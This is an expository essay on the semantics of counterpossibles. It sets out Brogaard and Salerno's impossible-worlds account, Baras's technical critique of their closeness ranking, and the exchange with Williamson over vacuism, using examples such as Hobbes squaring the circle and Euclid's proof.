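# Brogaard and Salerno's non-vacuist semantics for counterpossibles, and the dispute with Williamson

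## Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, and the case that some are false

A counterpossible is a sentence about what would have been the case if something impossible had been the case. The stock example concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, that is, to construct with ruler and compass a square of the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can do this. Now compare two claims:

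- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would not have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared.

The natural reaction is to accept the first and reject the second, since the children had no way of knowing what Hobbes was doing and had more pressing worries. But on the usual theory of such sentences, both are true, and so is any other sentence that begins with the same if-clause. The example goes back to Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997), which contrasted the first claim with a different falsehood, that if Hobbes had squared the circle then everything would have been the case. Later writers added the claim that the children would have cared, and *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) treats the pair as essentially Nolan's.

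A counterfactual is a sentence of the form "If p were true, then q would be true", where p is the antecedent and q is the consequent. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true, whatever their consequent, and non-vacuism is the view that some are true and some are false. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) built vacuism into their theories of counterfactuals, and it has been the default view since. Timothy Williamson calls it orthodoxy and defends it at length in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. Kocurek's survey of the debate, *Counterpossibles*, lists Nolan, Linda Zagzebski, David Vander Laan and Boris Kment among the non-vacuists. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno are also non-vacuists, but in *Remarks on counterpossibles* (2012) they want to keep classical logic and the general shape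 of Lewis's theory.

"Impossible" here means metaphysically impossible, so that things could not have been that way in the broadest objective sense of "could". Contradictions and false statements of mathematics are impossible in this sense. On the usual view, the supposition that water is hydrogen peroxide is too, although pure logic cannot reveal that. A supposition can be incompatible with what we know and still be possible. We know that thinking has occurred, but as Williamson points out, the universe could have stayed lifeless for ever, so "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" is an ordinary false counterfactual.

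### Lewis's truth condition

Lewis's theory uses possible worlds, complete ways things could have been. In its short form, a counterfactual is true when every closest p-world (world at which p is true) is also a q-world, where "closest" means most similar to the world in which someone utters the sentence. The short form fails when there is no closest p-world. Suppose a driver's blood alcohol is exactly at the legal limit. In some possible world she drank half a beer more, in a closer one a quarter more, and so on without end. Because there is no closest world to provide a counterexample, the short form makes both "If she had drunk any more, she would have been over the limit" and "If she had drunk any more, she would not have been over the limit" true, which is absurd. Lewis's more careful condition avoids this by making a counterfactual true if there is no p-world at all, or if some world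 where p and q both hold is closer than any world where p holds and q fails.

Brogaard and Salerno prefer another repair, on which a counterfactual is true just when q holds at all the most *relevantly* similar p-worlds. Every world in which the driver drank more is equally relevant, and in all of them she is over the limit. Their condition also explains an example from Alan Hájek, in which someone shorter than six feet says, "If I were at least six feet tall, I would be exactly six feet tall." Lewis's condition makes this sentence true, because a world where the speaker just reaches six feet is more similar to ours than one where the speaker is six foot one. The sentence sounds false because both heights are equally relevant in ordinary conversation. What counts as relevant varies with the conversation. If people are discussing Caesar's ruthlessness, it is true that he would have used nuclear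 weapons had he commanded in Iraq, but if they are discussing the military technology of his day, it is true that he would have used catapults.

The choice between these versions makes no difference for counterpossibles. "Every closest p-world is a q-world" is a universal claim, and a universal claim about nothing is vacuously true, meaning that it is true because it has no counterexample. In Kocurek's illustration, if there are no zebras in an office, then all the zebras in the office are wearing pants. Similarly, there is no possible world in which Hobbes squares the circle, so all such worlds are worlds where the children care, and all are worlds where they do not.

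Lewis mentioned a variant of his semantics that makes all counterpossibles false, but Williamson argues that truth is the more natural value. If only possible worlds matter, the truth-value of "If p were the case, q would be the case" depends on two sets, the p-worlds and the p-worlds that are also q-worlds. When p is impossible, both sets are empty whatever q is, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth-value. One of them is "If p were the case, p would be the case", which surely ought to be true, so they are all true. A non-vacuist has to deny the premise that only possible worlds matter.

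### Strict implication, and Lewis's two reasons

There is also a short argument for vacuism that does not mention worlds. Say that p strictly implies q when p could not be true without q being true. Write □ for "necessarily", ⊃ for the material conditional (false only when its first part is true and its second false), and □→ for the counterfactual. Then:

1. □(p ⊃ q) ⊃ (p □→ q). Strict implication brings the counterfactual with it.
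2. □¬p ⊃ □(p ⊃ q). An impossibility strictly implies everything.
3. Therefore □¬p ⊃ (p □→ q). If p is impossible, the counterfactual is true, whatever q is.

Line 2 is elementary modal logic, because if p cannot be true, it cannot be true while q is false. The argument depends mainly on line 1, which is hard to deny in ordinary cases. For example, cats could not be purple without being coloured, so if cats were purple, they would be coloured.

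Non-vacuists reject line 1 for impossible antecedents, but most versions of the view keep it for possible ones. Purple cats are possible, so the restricted rule covers them. Kocurek offers an inference that many people find specious: necessarily, Hobbes did not square the circle; therefore, if he had, he would have ended world hunger. But Kocurek also cautions that the inference sounds less bad if the premise reads "Necessarily, if Hobbes squared the circle, he ended world hunger". Perhaps people are objecting to the idea that an impossibility implies everything, which anyone who accepts classical logic already accepts.

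Lewis gave two brief reasons for vacuism. The first is that we cannot really entertain an impossible antecedent as a supposition, so the proper response is to shrug and say, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Brogaard and Salerno reply that this shows at most that some counterpossibles are trivially true. To show that all of them are, Lewis would have to assume that nobody can entertain any impossibility, but people plainly do entertain some, including some that they know to be impossible. Lewis's second reason is that a counterfactual ought to be true whenever its antecedent logically implies its consequent, and a self-contradictory antecedent logically implies anything. Brogaard and Salerno answer that this principle holds without exception only if no counterpossibles are false, so someone who thinks some are false will not find it obvious.

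That answer has some force, but Williamson points out that it treats Lewis's second reason as if it concerned strict implication, when it concerns *logical* implication. If "Water is hydrogen peroxide" is impossible, it strictly implies everything, but it is not a contradiction and does not logically imply that pigs fly. A moderate non-vacuist could therefore grant Lewis's point about contradictions and still hold that some other counterpossibles are false. Brogaard and Salerno cannot take this position, because they count as false the claim that if a shirt had been red and non-red all over, it would have been green. They therefore have to resist Lewis's argument. Williamson sets out that argument from the principle that whatever follows logically from the consequences of a supposition is itself a consequence of the supposition. Every supposition is a consequence of itself, and everything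 follows logically from a contradiction, so if a contradiction were true, everything would be. To block this conclusion, a non-vacuist must say that logical deduction under an impossible supposition can lead from a true counterfactual to a false one.

Lewis also observed that we would not confidently deny even a sentence as odd as "If there were a largest prime, pigs would fly". Vander Laan, in *Counterpossibles and Similarity* (2004), explains this reluctance using Lewis's own rule that hearers charitably choose a context that makes what someone says true. We take the speaker to mean that a largest prime is out of the question, so we don't object. Our reluctance is then compatible with the sentence being false in a mathematics classroom. Lewis admitted that his reasons were less than decisive.

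### Impossible worlds

On a theory like Lewis's, a counterpossible can be false only if there is a world where its antecedent is true and its consequent is not. The antecedent is true at no possible world, so non-vacuists add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. Nolan holds that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. Lewis could not accept this, because he took other worlds to be concrete universes like our own, and a contradiction in a concrete universe would be literally true. Most philosophers think of worlds as something more abstract, such as sets of sentences. They can easily add impossible worlds, because a set that contains "Hobbes squared the circle" is the same kind of object as a set that does not.

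For Brogaard and Salerno, a world is a maximal set of sentences, which means that for every sentence, it contains that sentence, its negation, or both. An impossible world is a maximal set that is not deductively closed, so it lacks some of the logical consequences of what it contains. They also count the "absurd world", which contains every sentence, as impossible. Worlds that are not closed are essential because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If every world had to be closed, only the absurd world would contain a contradiction, and any counterfactual with a contradictory antecedent would again be true.

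The truth condition is the same as before, except that the closest worlds no longer have to be possible. "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the children would have cared" is false because the children do not care at the closest worlds where he does so. Whether such a counterfactual is true therefore depends largely on which impossible worlds are closest, and Brogaard and Salerno rank these worlds first by how well they preserve the facts held fixed in the conversation.

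### The positive case

A non-vacuist semantics is worth having only if some counterpossibles are false. Brogaard and Salerno begin with examples, including the Hobbes sentence. Another example concerns intuitionistic logic, a rival to classical logic that does not accept every instance of the law of excluded middle ("p or not p"). It is the claim that if intuitionistic logic were correct, excluded middle would still hold without restriction. If classical logic is correct, and necessarily so, this claim is a counterpossible, and vacuism makes it true. But it looks plainly false to anyone who knows what intuitionistic logic is. A subtler example is the absurd sentence "If it had actually been raining, it would not have been raining", said on a dry day. Its antecedent is impossible because "actually" picks out our own world, and there is no possible world in which it is true that it is raining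 in ours.

A vacuist can put single examples down to error, and Williamson does, blaming a rule of thumb that is reliable only for possible antecedents. The next argument sets a counterpossible inside a longer piece of reasoning. A graduate student is convinced that his counterexample would have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem, if only the theorem had been false. His advisor disagrees, since there is no telling which counterexample would have done it. The student suspects prejudice against graduate students. Not at all, says the advisor: even if you finish your degree, it will still be false that you would have refuted the theorem had it been false. From this innocent remark a vacuist advisor could go on to reason as follows:

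1. Necessarily, Fermat's Last Theorem is true. (Premise.)
2. So it is impossible that the theorem is false. (From 1.)
3. So if the theorem had been false, you would have proved it false. (From 2, by vacuism.)
4. If you finish graduate school, it is not the case that if the theorem had been false, you would have proved it false. (Premise.)
5. So you will not finish graduate school. (From 3 and 4.)

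Nobody can learn a student's prospects from this argument. Line 2 only rewords line 1, and line 5 is modus tollens, the inference from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". Line 3 is the only step that depends on vacuism, and Brogaard and Salerno conclude that vacuism is at fault.

The vacuist can reject line 4. If the counterfactual in line 3 is true, it will remain true after the student graduates, so the advisor's remark is wrong about any student who does graduate. The argument is then valid but has a bad premise. This reply is consistent, but the advisor's remark sounds obviously right, and the vacuist must explain that away as well. So the case rests on the same kind of judgment as the Hobbes pair, but it also shows that the judgment survives when the counterpossible is under a negation inside another conditional.

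The third argument appeals to philosophical practice. Many philosophical theories are either necessarily true or impossible, yet their opponents argue about what would follow from them. Brogaard and Salerno believe that if presentism (the view that only the present exists) had been true, there would have been no relations across time, and that if Plato's theory of recollection were right, we would have existed before birth. They disbelieve the same conditionals with their consequents negated. Nolan makes the same point about the history of philosophy. Leibniz's and Spinoza's metaphysics may both be impossible, but it would be absurd for a historian to be unable to say that different things are true according to each. Brogaard and Salerno argue that if all counterpossibles were trivial, much of this work would be vacuous and uninformative.

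They also consider the reply that such sentences are shorthand for something possible. For example, "If 2 + 2 were 5, my teachers would have been wrong" might be about what would have happened if the numerals had meant something else. Paraphrases like this work for some examples, but the example of the shirt that is red and non-red all over has no obvious paraphrase. A list of paraphrases also does not explain why speakers should mean something other than what they say with counterpossibles but not with ordinary counterfactuals.

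Williamson answers the complaint about triviality by arguing that vacuism implies only that counterpossibles are vacuously true. Brogaard and Salerno's definition of a trivial sentence also requires it to be uninformative, in the sense that its consequent contributes nothing to its truth-value, its meaning or our understanding of it. On the standard account of "every", "Every unicorn is a fish" is true because there are no unicorns, but "is a fish" still contributes to its meaning, and a person can understand the sentence without knowing whether unicorns exist. The same is true of counterpossibles. Someone unsure whether Plato and Socrates were one man could even learn that they were not from a trusted friend who says that if Plato had been Socrates, 2 + 2 would have been 5, since the consequent is impossible and so the antecedent must be too.

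A sentence can be true and still be unfit for some uses. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true according to vacuists, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by citing it. A proof may rely only on what is already established, and nobody could have established this conditional on vacuist grounds without first proving the theorem. Other truths are misleading to assert. In a discussion of seventeenth-century politics, "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become Lord Chancellor" suggests some political connection between the two. A speaker whose only ground is that the circle cannot be squared should say that instead.

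This answers the third argument as Brogaard and Salerno state it, since vacuism does not make counterpossible philosophy meaningless or uninformative. But they also claim that philosophers take one member of such a pair to be true and the other to be *false*, and the reply does not address that claim. It also leaves the intuitionistic example unanswered, along with the graduate student example, in which the advisor denies the truth of the counterfactual, not its usefulness. Kocurek reports linguistic evidence that supports the same conclusion. When a sentence is merely too trivial to assert, denying it sounds terrible, as in "It's not the case that if you lose, you lose". But it does not sound odd to deny, in the same form of words, that Hobbes would have ended world hunger had he squared the circle. Williamson agrees that conversational impropriety is not the main reason such sentences seem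 false, which is why he needs a separate account of the error.

The last argument is that false counterpossibles allow an account of essence. Kit Fine had objected to the idea that a thing's essential properties are just those it must have if it exists. A wooden table called Tabby must belong to the set whose only member is Tabby, yet belonging to a set seems to be no part of what it is to be that table. Brogaard and Salerno add a second condition: x is essentially F only if, had nothing been F, x would not have existed. They say that Tabby might still have existed if there had been no sets, and since sets exist necessarily, this explanation requires a counterpossible to be false. Williamson replies by letting F be "member of a set whose only member is Tabby". Tabby must be F if it exists, and had nothing been F, Tabby would not have existed, because if it had, it would have been a member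 of such a set. Both conditions hold, so the analysis makes set membership essential to Tabby, which is the result Brogaard and Salerno wanted to avoid. In a footnote they suggest a further requirement, that there might still have been Fs even if x had not existed. This blocks the counterexample, but Williamson points out that it also makes being Tabby inessential to Tabby. His objection counts only against the account of essence, because the conditional it relies on is not a counterpossible. Its antecedent is possible, since Tabby might never have existed, and then nothing would have been F.

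## How Brogaard and Salerno rank impossible worlds

Brogaard and Salerno count any maximal set of sentences as a world, and a sentence as true at a world if the set contains it, so some of their worlds are very incoherent. In *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* (2019), the philosopher Dan Baras gives the example of a world that contains p, "if p then q", "not q" and "classical logic is true of this world". For almost any counterpossible, then, there is some world where the antecedent is true and the consequent is not. Whether the counterpossible is true depends on whether any such world is among the closest, and so almost entirely on how the worlds are ranked.

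Brogaard and Salerno define a possible world as any deductively closed world except the absurd one. This definition also needs a small repair. "Water is not H2O" is metaphysically impossible on the usual view, but it is not a logical contradiction. Baras notes that a set containing it might therefore be deductively closed without containing every sentence, and the set would then be a possible world under the definition. Brogaard and Salerno could add that a possible world must contain every metaphysically necessary truth, and their examples about water make sense only if they do.

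### Why they do not weaken the logic

Paraconsistent logics offer another way to stop a contradiction from implying everything, because they reject the classical rule responsible, called explosion. One could keep every world deductively closed, but under a paraconsistent logic. An impossible antecedent would then bring with it only its paraconsistent consequences.

Brogaard and Salerno argue that no weakening of this kind can work. Let L be any weaker logic, however weak, and consider the conditional "If L were not the correct logic, then all and only the theorems of L would be valid." This is plainly false. But if every world obeys L, the consequent holds at every world, so no world can make the conditional false.

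They take the general point from Nolan, who observes that for just about any logical principle there is a logic that rejects it. In one system even "A, therefore A" is invalid, and people can still reason sensibly about what would follow if that system were correct. Nolan is uncomfortable with a defender of L insisting that even impossible worlds obey the rules of L, because then some impossibilities would be true at impossible worlds and others would be true nowhere. Brogaard and Salerno therefore keep classical logic but allow worlds that are not closed under it.

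### Counting actual truths

Brogaard and Salerno also have to choose what worlds are made of. On Bertrand Russell's view, a proposition contains the things it is about. Water is H2O, so the proposition that water is not H2O would be the same as the proposition that H2O is not H2O. If worlds were sets of such propositions, "If water had not been H2O, H2O would not have been H2O" would be true. They think that H2O would still have been H2O, so they build worlds from sentences, which distinguish the two claims.

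Nolan proposed that the closest impossible worlds are the ones most similar to ours in relevant respects, but he didn't say what that similarity consists in. Brogaard and Salerno turn his proposal into a simple rule that one world is closer than another if more of its relevant sentences express actual truths. They test the rule on pairs of worlds that match ours except in the sentences they mention.

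Model 1 has two worlds, and water is not H2O at either. At one, water is XYZ, the philosophers' name for an imaginary liquid that looks and behaves like water. The other contains both "water is not H2O" and "water is H2O". Since "water is H2O" is actually true, the contradictory world contains more actual truths and is closer. The rule therefore makes "If water had not been H2O, it would have been H2O" true.

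A natural fix is to require that a closer world not contain more formal contradictions. The problem remains in Model 2, which replaces the contradictory world with one where water is a monkey. Neither world now contains a contradiction, and both contain the same number of relevant falsehoods, so they are equally close. The rule then makes it false that water would still not have been a monkey if it had not been H2O, because water is a monkey at one of the closest worlds.

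Model 3 compares two worlds where paraconsistent logic is correct, but explosion is valid at only one of them. Assuming classical logic is in fact correct, the world where explosion is valid contains more truths, so the rule ranks it closer. This makes the conditional "If paraconsistent logic were correct, explosion would still be valid" true. Anyone who knows what "paraconsistent" means will reject this, because a paraconsistent logic is by definition one in which explosion is invalid.

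Brogaard and Salerno conclude that the rule fails because it ignores a priori connections, which a speaker can recognise just by understanding the words. For example, someone who understands "paraconsistent logic is correct" can tell that explosion would then be invalid.

### The definition of closeness

Brogaard and Salerno borrow their notion of the a priori from the two-dimensionalists, philosophers such as David Chalmers who let what is a priori vary with how a speaker uses words. But two-dimensionalists stipulate that every truth of logic and mathematics is a priori. If "explosion is valid" were a priori, it would follow a priori from anything, including "paraconsistent logic is correct". Brogaard and Salerno therefore assume that no logical truth is a priori by default, and mark the difference with an asterisk. For a given speaker in a given context, P a priori* implies Q just when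 Q is a relevant a priori consequence of P. They do not define the a priori any further.

Their definition of closeness is as follows. Let the base world be the one at which we are evaluating the conditional, usually our own. An impossible world w₁ is closer to the base world than an impossible world w₂ if and only if one of these holds:

- **Background facts:** w₁ contains fewer sentences that are formally inconsistent with the relevant background facts than w₂ does.
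- **Implications, in case of a tie:** w₁ and w₂ contain equally many such sentences, and w₁ preserves more a priori* implications between sentences than w₂ does.

Background facts come first because ordinary counterfactuals already depend on them. In an example from Frank Jackson, John would be hurt if he jumped from a tenth-floor window, provided we hold fixed that nothing lies between the window and the ground. If we instead hold fixed that he is too sensible to jump without a safety net, he would not be hurt.

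In the paraconsistent example, suppose the conversation does not hold fixed whether explosion is valid. Both worlds contain "paraconsistent logic is correct", so any conflict between that sentence and the background facts arises at both, and the worlds tie. The tie-breaker then favours the world where explosion is invalid, because it preserves the implication from "paraconsistent logic is correct" to "explosion is not valid". The account therefore correctly counts "If paraconsistent logic were correct, explosion would still be valid" as false.

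But if the speakers do hold fixed that explosion is valid, the world where it is invalid has an extra conflict with the background facts. That world therefore ranks as more distant before implications are considered, and the conditional is true. Brogaard and Salerno discuss only the implications in this example, so they must be assuming that the validity of explosion is not a background fact.

The tie-breaker also makes a world where water is XYZ closer than one where water is a monkey. "Water is not a monkey" is a priori* for anyone who has the word "water", but "water is H2O" is not a priori* for someone who has yet to learn what water is made of. Similarly, "H2O is H2O" is a priori* for every minimally rational speaker, so if water had not been H2O, H2O would still have been H2O. This explains why counterpossibles are opaque, meaning that swapping "water" for "H2O" can change their truth-value.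 It is a priori* that water is water, but it need not be a priori* that water is H2O.

Whether a counterpossible is true can depend on what the conversation holds fixed. Model 4 evaluates the sentence "If 2 + 2 had been 5, 2 + 2 would actually have been 5" using two worlds. Both contain "2 + 2 = 5", but one adds "2 + 2 is actually 5" and the other adds "2 + 2 is not actually 5". If we hold fixed that 2 + 2 is not actually 5, the first world has an extra conflict, and the sentence is false. If we do not, the worlds rank equally, and the sentence is true because "2 + 2 = 5" a priori* implies "2 + 2 is actually 5". Brogaard and Salerno accept both results.

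They handle "If it had actually been raining, it would not have been raining" in a similar way. On a dry day, the standard account of "actually" would make the antecedent true at no world, not even the absurd one. But if a sentence is true at a world just when the world contains it, some impossible worlds contain "it is actually raining". The closest of these also contain "it is raining", because "it is actually raining" a priori* implies it, so the conditional is false.

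The definition does not rank impossible worlds against possible ones. This makes no difference to counterpossibles, whose antecedents are true only at impossible worlds, but it matters for a general theory of counterfactuals. Nolan was tempted to put every possible world closer than any impossible one, while suspecting that there are exceptions. *Counterpossibles and Similarity* offers a possible exception. A student writes a program that searches for proofs in a formal system and prints a message if it proves the system's Gödel sentence, which the system cannot prove. The instructor remarks that if the program printed the message, the system would have proved something it couldn't. The remark sounds true, and a computer could print the message, but the consequent is impossible. If the remark is true, some impossible world is closer than every possible world where the message appears.

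### What the definition implies

Baras shows that the definition has consequences that Brogaard and Salerno did not foresee. If our world is consistent, then for any antecedent p, we can build a new world from all the sentences true at ours plus p. The background facts are among the sentences true at our world, so only p can conflict with them in the new world. No other world containing p can have fewer conflicts with the background facts. So at the closest p-worlds, no sentence conflicts with the background facts, except perhaps p.

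Next, suppose that the background facts formally imply some sentence q. Then "not q" conflicts with them, and the closest p-worlds cannot contain it. Since worlds are maximal, they must contain q instead. Any consequent that the background facts formally imply therefore comes out true, whatever the antecedent. (The proof needs one exception, for the case where "not q" is the antecedent itself.)

This confirms that Brogaard and Salerno cannot treat "explosion is valid" as a background fact in the paraconsistent example. Baras finds signs that they do treat it as relevant, but the passages he cites concern the counting rule that they later reject, so they may be free to exclude it.

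The case is harder when the background facts include that the antecedent is false. If we hold fixed that paraconsistent logic is not correct, the background facts also imply that it is not not not correct. It is then true that if paraconsistent logic were correct, it would not not not be correct. Baras thinks a non-vacuist should call this false, and concludes that the background facts must never imply that the antecedent is false. But Brogaard and Salerno allow such background facts elsewhere. They accept that where a conversation assumes that water is H2O and not XYZ, it is true that if water had been XYZ and not H2O, it would still have been H2O. They would have to give up this result to adopt Baras's restriction.

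The restriction is also impossible to satisfy when the antecedent is a contradiction, because the negation of a contradiction is a logical truth, which any set of facts implies. So whatever we hold fixed, if my shirt had been red and non-red all over, it would not not not have been red and non-red all over.

The same proof shows that every classical logical truth holds in the closest worlds, apart from one whose negation is the antecedent. Classical logic therefore constrains those worlds through the background facts, which undermines the decision not to treat logical truths as a priori by default. "If intuitionistic logic were correct, excluded middle would still be valid" can remain false, because "excluded middle is valid" is a claim about logic and not a formal logical truth. But "If intuitionistic logic were correct, then r or not r" comes out true for every sentence r, even though intuitionists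 do not accept every instance of "r or not r".

Baras's other main result, which concerns the tie-breaker, is that adding actual truths to an impossible world never moves it further from ours. The added sentences cannot conflict with the background facts, because both are true at our world. They also cannot reduce the number of implications preserved, because every sentence that was in the impossible world is still there.

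Adding "water is H2O" to one of the closest worlds where water is not H2O gives a world that is at least as close, so it is also among the closest. If "might" means true at some closest world where the antecedent holds, it follows that if water had not been H2O, it might have been H2O. The same argument works for any actual truth, so if Hobbes had squared the circle, he might not have squared it.

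### Baras's amendment and the problem of counting

The trouble arises because the tie-breaker counts the implications a world preserves but not the ones it violates. Baras considers an amendment that counts clashes instead. A clash is a sentence that is formally inconsistent with something another sentence in the same world a priori* implies. If two worlds tie on the background facts, the one with fewer clashes is closer. Adding "water is H2O" to a world that contains "water is not H2O" now creates a clash, so it may move the world further away.

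An added clash moves a world further away only if the world had none before, because a world with one clash has infinitely many. Suppose that p a priori* implies "not q", and that a world contains both p and q. Since the world is maximal, it also contains infinitely many sentences made by putting "not" in front of q some number of times. Each of these sentences clashes with p or q. Those with an even number of negations are inconsistent with "not q", which p a priori* implies, and those with an odd number are inconsistent with q, which a priori* implies itself.

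So there are only worlds with no clashes and worlds with infinitely many, and there is nothing left to count. Counting conflicts with the background facts becomes unnecessary too, if those facts never imply that the antecedent is false. In that case the world built by adding p to ours has no conflicts, so any world with even one conflict is not among the closest. Baras argues that the amended account then reduces to the following. "If p were the case, q would be the case" is true just when at least one of these holds:

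- q is the same sentence as p.
- The background facts formally imply q.
- p and the background facts, with whatever those facts formally imply, together a priori* imply q or something that formally implies q, and some world contains all of these sentences without a clash.

He does not claim to fully prove the last condition, because there is no independent test for a priori* implication. The condition also has an awkward result for contradictions. A contradiction clashes with every other sentence, so it never appears in a world without clashes. The condition therefore makes "If France were a monarchy and not a monarchy, it would be a monarchy" false unless the background facts imply the consequent, whereas *Counterpossibles and Similarity* treats this conditional as clearly true.

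Williamson had already doubted that counting sentences could usefully measure closeness when both worlds contain a countable infinity of them, that is, as many as there are whole numbers. The original tie-breaker has this problem. If every sentence a priori* implies itself, every world preserves infinitely many implications. Brogaard and Salerno assume for simplicity that worlds contain only countably many sentences, so all these infinities are the same size. Taken literally, the tie-breaker therefore cannot rank one world closer than another, and it does not give the result they want in the paraconsistent example.

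One could avoid this by comparing which clashes two worlds contain instead of counting them. A world would be closer if its clashes were some but not all of the other's, which is possible even when both sets are infinite. Many pairs of worlds would remain unranked, since each might contain clashes that the other lacks. The results about background facts would stay the same, because the world built by adding p to ours has no clash except perhaps p itself, and every other p-world has that clash too.

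Counting has other drawbacks even when the numbers are finite. It gives every relevant difference the same weight, whereas Lewis thought context could make some differences matter more than others. Baras adds that the result might depend on the language, since one language may need more sentences than another to express the same facts.

The account therefore depends heavily on the background facts, and Brogaard and Salerno give no general way to identify them. In the Hobbes example, the most natural explanation of why the children would not have cared is that their not caring is a background fact. But then the consequent is true because we have decided to hold it fixed. Baras points out that a defender can do the same for any conditional whose consequent is actually true. If the consequent is false, the defender can say that the antecedent a priori* implies it, perhaps together with some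 well-chosen facts. Similar choices can make a conditional false. He concludes that the amended account makes no substantial predictions, although he does not think this shows that the account is false.

Lewis's theory also leaves a good deal to context, as the example of Caesar in Iraq shows. But his worlds are all possible, so whatever a conversation holds fixed, the logical consequences of the antecedent hold at every world where the antecedent does. Brogaard and Salerno gave up that constraint to make some counterpossibles false. They meant a priori* implication to replace it, but they treat that notion as basic and let it vary from speaker to speaker. Williamson also objects to combining this epistemic standard with Lewis's objective one. Their account can accommodate our judgments about Hobbes and intuitionistic logic once we have made them, but it gives little help with a counterpossible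 whose truth-value we do not already know.

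## Williamson's arguments and the replies

Williamson's main objections apply to almost any semantics with impossible worlds. They concern what we may infer from an impossible supposition, and whether we should trust our judgment that some counterpossibles are false.

### If 5 + 7 were 13

A teacher asks a man what 5 + 7 is. He answers 11, but mistakenly believes that he answered 13. Non-vacuists will say that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum wrong, and that it is false that he would have got it right. Williamson thinks this contrast disappears when we work out what else would be true if 5 + 7 were 13. Brogaard and Salerno expand his one-sentence derivation as follows:

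- Step 1: If 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + 6 would be 12.
- Step 2: If 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + 5 would be 11.
- Steps 3 to 11 go on in the same way, ending with: if 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + −4 would be 2.
- Step 12: If 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + −5 would be 1.
- Step 13: Since 5 + −5 is 0, if 5 + 7 were 13, 0 would be 1.

The man gave 0 right answers. If 0 were 1, he would also have given 1 right answer, and so would have got the sum both right and wrong. Both conditionals are then true, as vacuism implies.

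Brogaard and Salerno reject step 13 because it swaps "0" for "5 + −5" inside a counterpossible, and they hold that counterpossibles are opaque. This reply is not very secure, because they allow a swap when the new sentence follows a priori from the old one, as with "Clark Kent" and "Superman" for speakers who use both names for one man. Anyone who can follow the derivation knows that 5 + −5 is 0, so Brogaard and Salerno would need to explain why this swap is different.

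Their other answer is that steps 2 to 12 need further justification if worlds don't have to be deductively closed. Let W be a world that contains "5 + 7 = 13", "the number of right answers he gave was 0" and "the number of right answers he gave was not 1". W need not contain the rest of the derivation. It also seems closer than a world where he gave both 0 and 1 right answers, because it conflicts with fewer of the facts we normally hold fixed. If W is among the closest worlds, he would have got the sum wrong and not right.

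In their original reply, in the May 2007 issue of The Reasoner, Brogaard and Salerno objected only to Williamson's conclusion that if the number of answers I gave were 0, it would be 1. They said that this is plainly false at possible worlds, but becomes a harmless truth if we add "if 0 were 1" to the antecedent. Baker criticised their note in *A Counter On Counterpossibles* (2007), and Brogaard and Salerno set out the longer derivation and the world W in the July 2007 issue.

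Baker also objected to Brogaard and Salerno's claim that much of philosophy would lose some of its substance if every counterpossible were trivially true. On their own view, Baker argued, this claim is a counterpossible, so it would itself be trivially true in the situation it describes. They replied that they were asserting it in the actual world, where not all counterpossibles are trivially true.

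### Euclid's proof

Williamson's rejoinder is that the same answers would condemn ordinary mathematics. Write p! for the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. A version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime then runs:

1. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime. (Dividing it by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime would divide it.)
2. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite, that is, not prime. (It is larger than p.)
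3. So if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite.
4. Nothing is both, so there is no largest prime.

Mathematicians do not add a discussion of which impossible worlds are closest. If omitting this is a fault in the derivation about 5 + 7, it is a fault here too. Williamson generalises the point to any hidden impossibility that leads by a long deduction to an obvious one. Non-vacuists want to deny that if the hidden impossibility were true, the obvious one would be too, but a proof by contradiction uses that conditional.

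In one of their two replies, Berto and colleagues say that the counterfactuals are only a manner of speaking, used to signal that "p is the largest prime" is an assumption the proof will later discard. Williamson had anticipated this, and answers that non-vacuists would then need an error theory of their own to explain why such careful reasoners mistook loose speech for strict speech.

Their other reply appeals to context. People following a proof hold the ordinary facts of arithmetic fixed, which makes lines 1 to 3 true. In other conversations, people hold less fixed. Someone discussing finitism, the view that there are only finitely many numbers, could correctly say that a greatest prime would exist if a greatest number did. Berto and colleagues treat the sum in the same way. We can conclude that the man would have got it wrong by holding fixed only that the question was about 5 + 7, that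 he answered 11, and that 11 is not 13. If we also hold fixed the rules for subtracting 1 from each side, we can conclude that he would have got it right, but it is odd to insist on those rules while supposing that 5 + 7 is 13.

Williamson finds the appeal to context too easy, since one could use it against any valid argument. He adds that if context decided whether we hold mathematics fixed, line 3 should make us stop doing so, because it shows that the antecedent is untenable if we continue. But the proof remains compelling. Williamson's side of this exchange seems to me the weaker one, because people who set out to prove something by contradiction are looking for an absurd conclusion, so finding one gives them no reason to change what they hold fixed.

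However, Brogaard and Salerno cannot simply borrow this reply. When p is 5, p! + 1 is 121, which is 11 × 11, so "5! + 1 is prime" conflicts with the background facts if we hold arithmetic fixed. By Baras's result, no sentence true at the closest worlds conflicts with those facts, except perhaps the antecedent. Brogaard and Salerno's definition therefore makes line 1 false for p = 5. For p = 3 it makes line 2 false, because 3! + 1 is 7, which is prime. Berto and colleagues avoid this problem by letting context select worlds where p! + 1 is both prime and composite, but they give no general rule for when it does so.

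Dickson (2022), in *Against Vacuism*, explains the disagreement by distinguishing two uses of counterfactuals. A detective who says "If the victim had been shot, there would be gunshot residue" is testing a hypothesis, and holds everything else fixed to see whether the hypothesis fails. A cyclist with a burst tyre who says "If I had driven, I wouldn't have been late" already knows that the antecedent is false, and has to set aside having cycled in order to suppose it true. According to Dickson, Williamson is testing whether 5 + 7 could be 13, while Brogaard and Salerno are supposing that it is. A non-vacuist can then accept Williamson's whole derivation as a good test.

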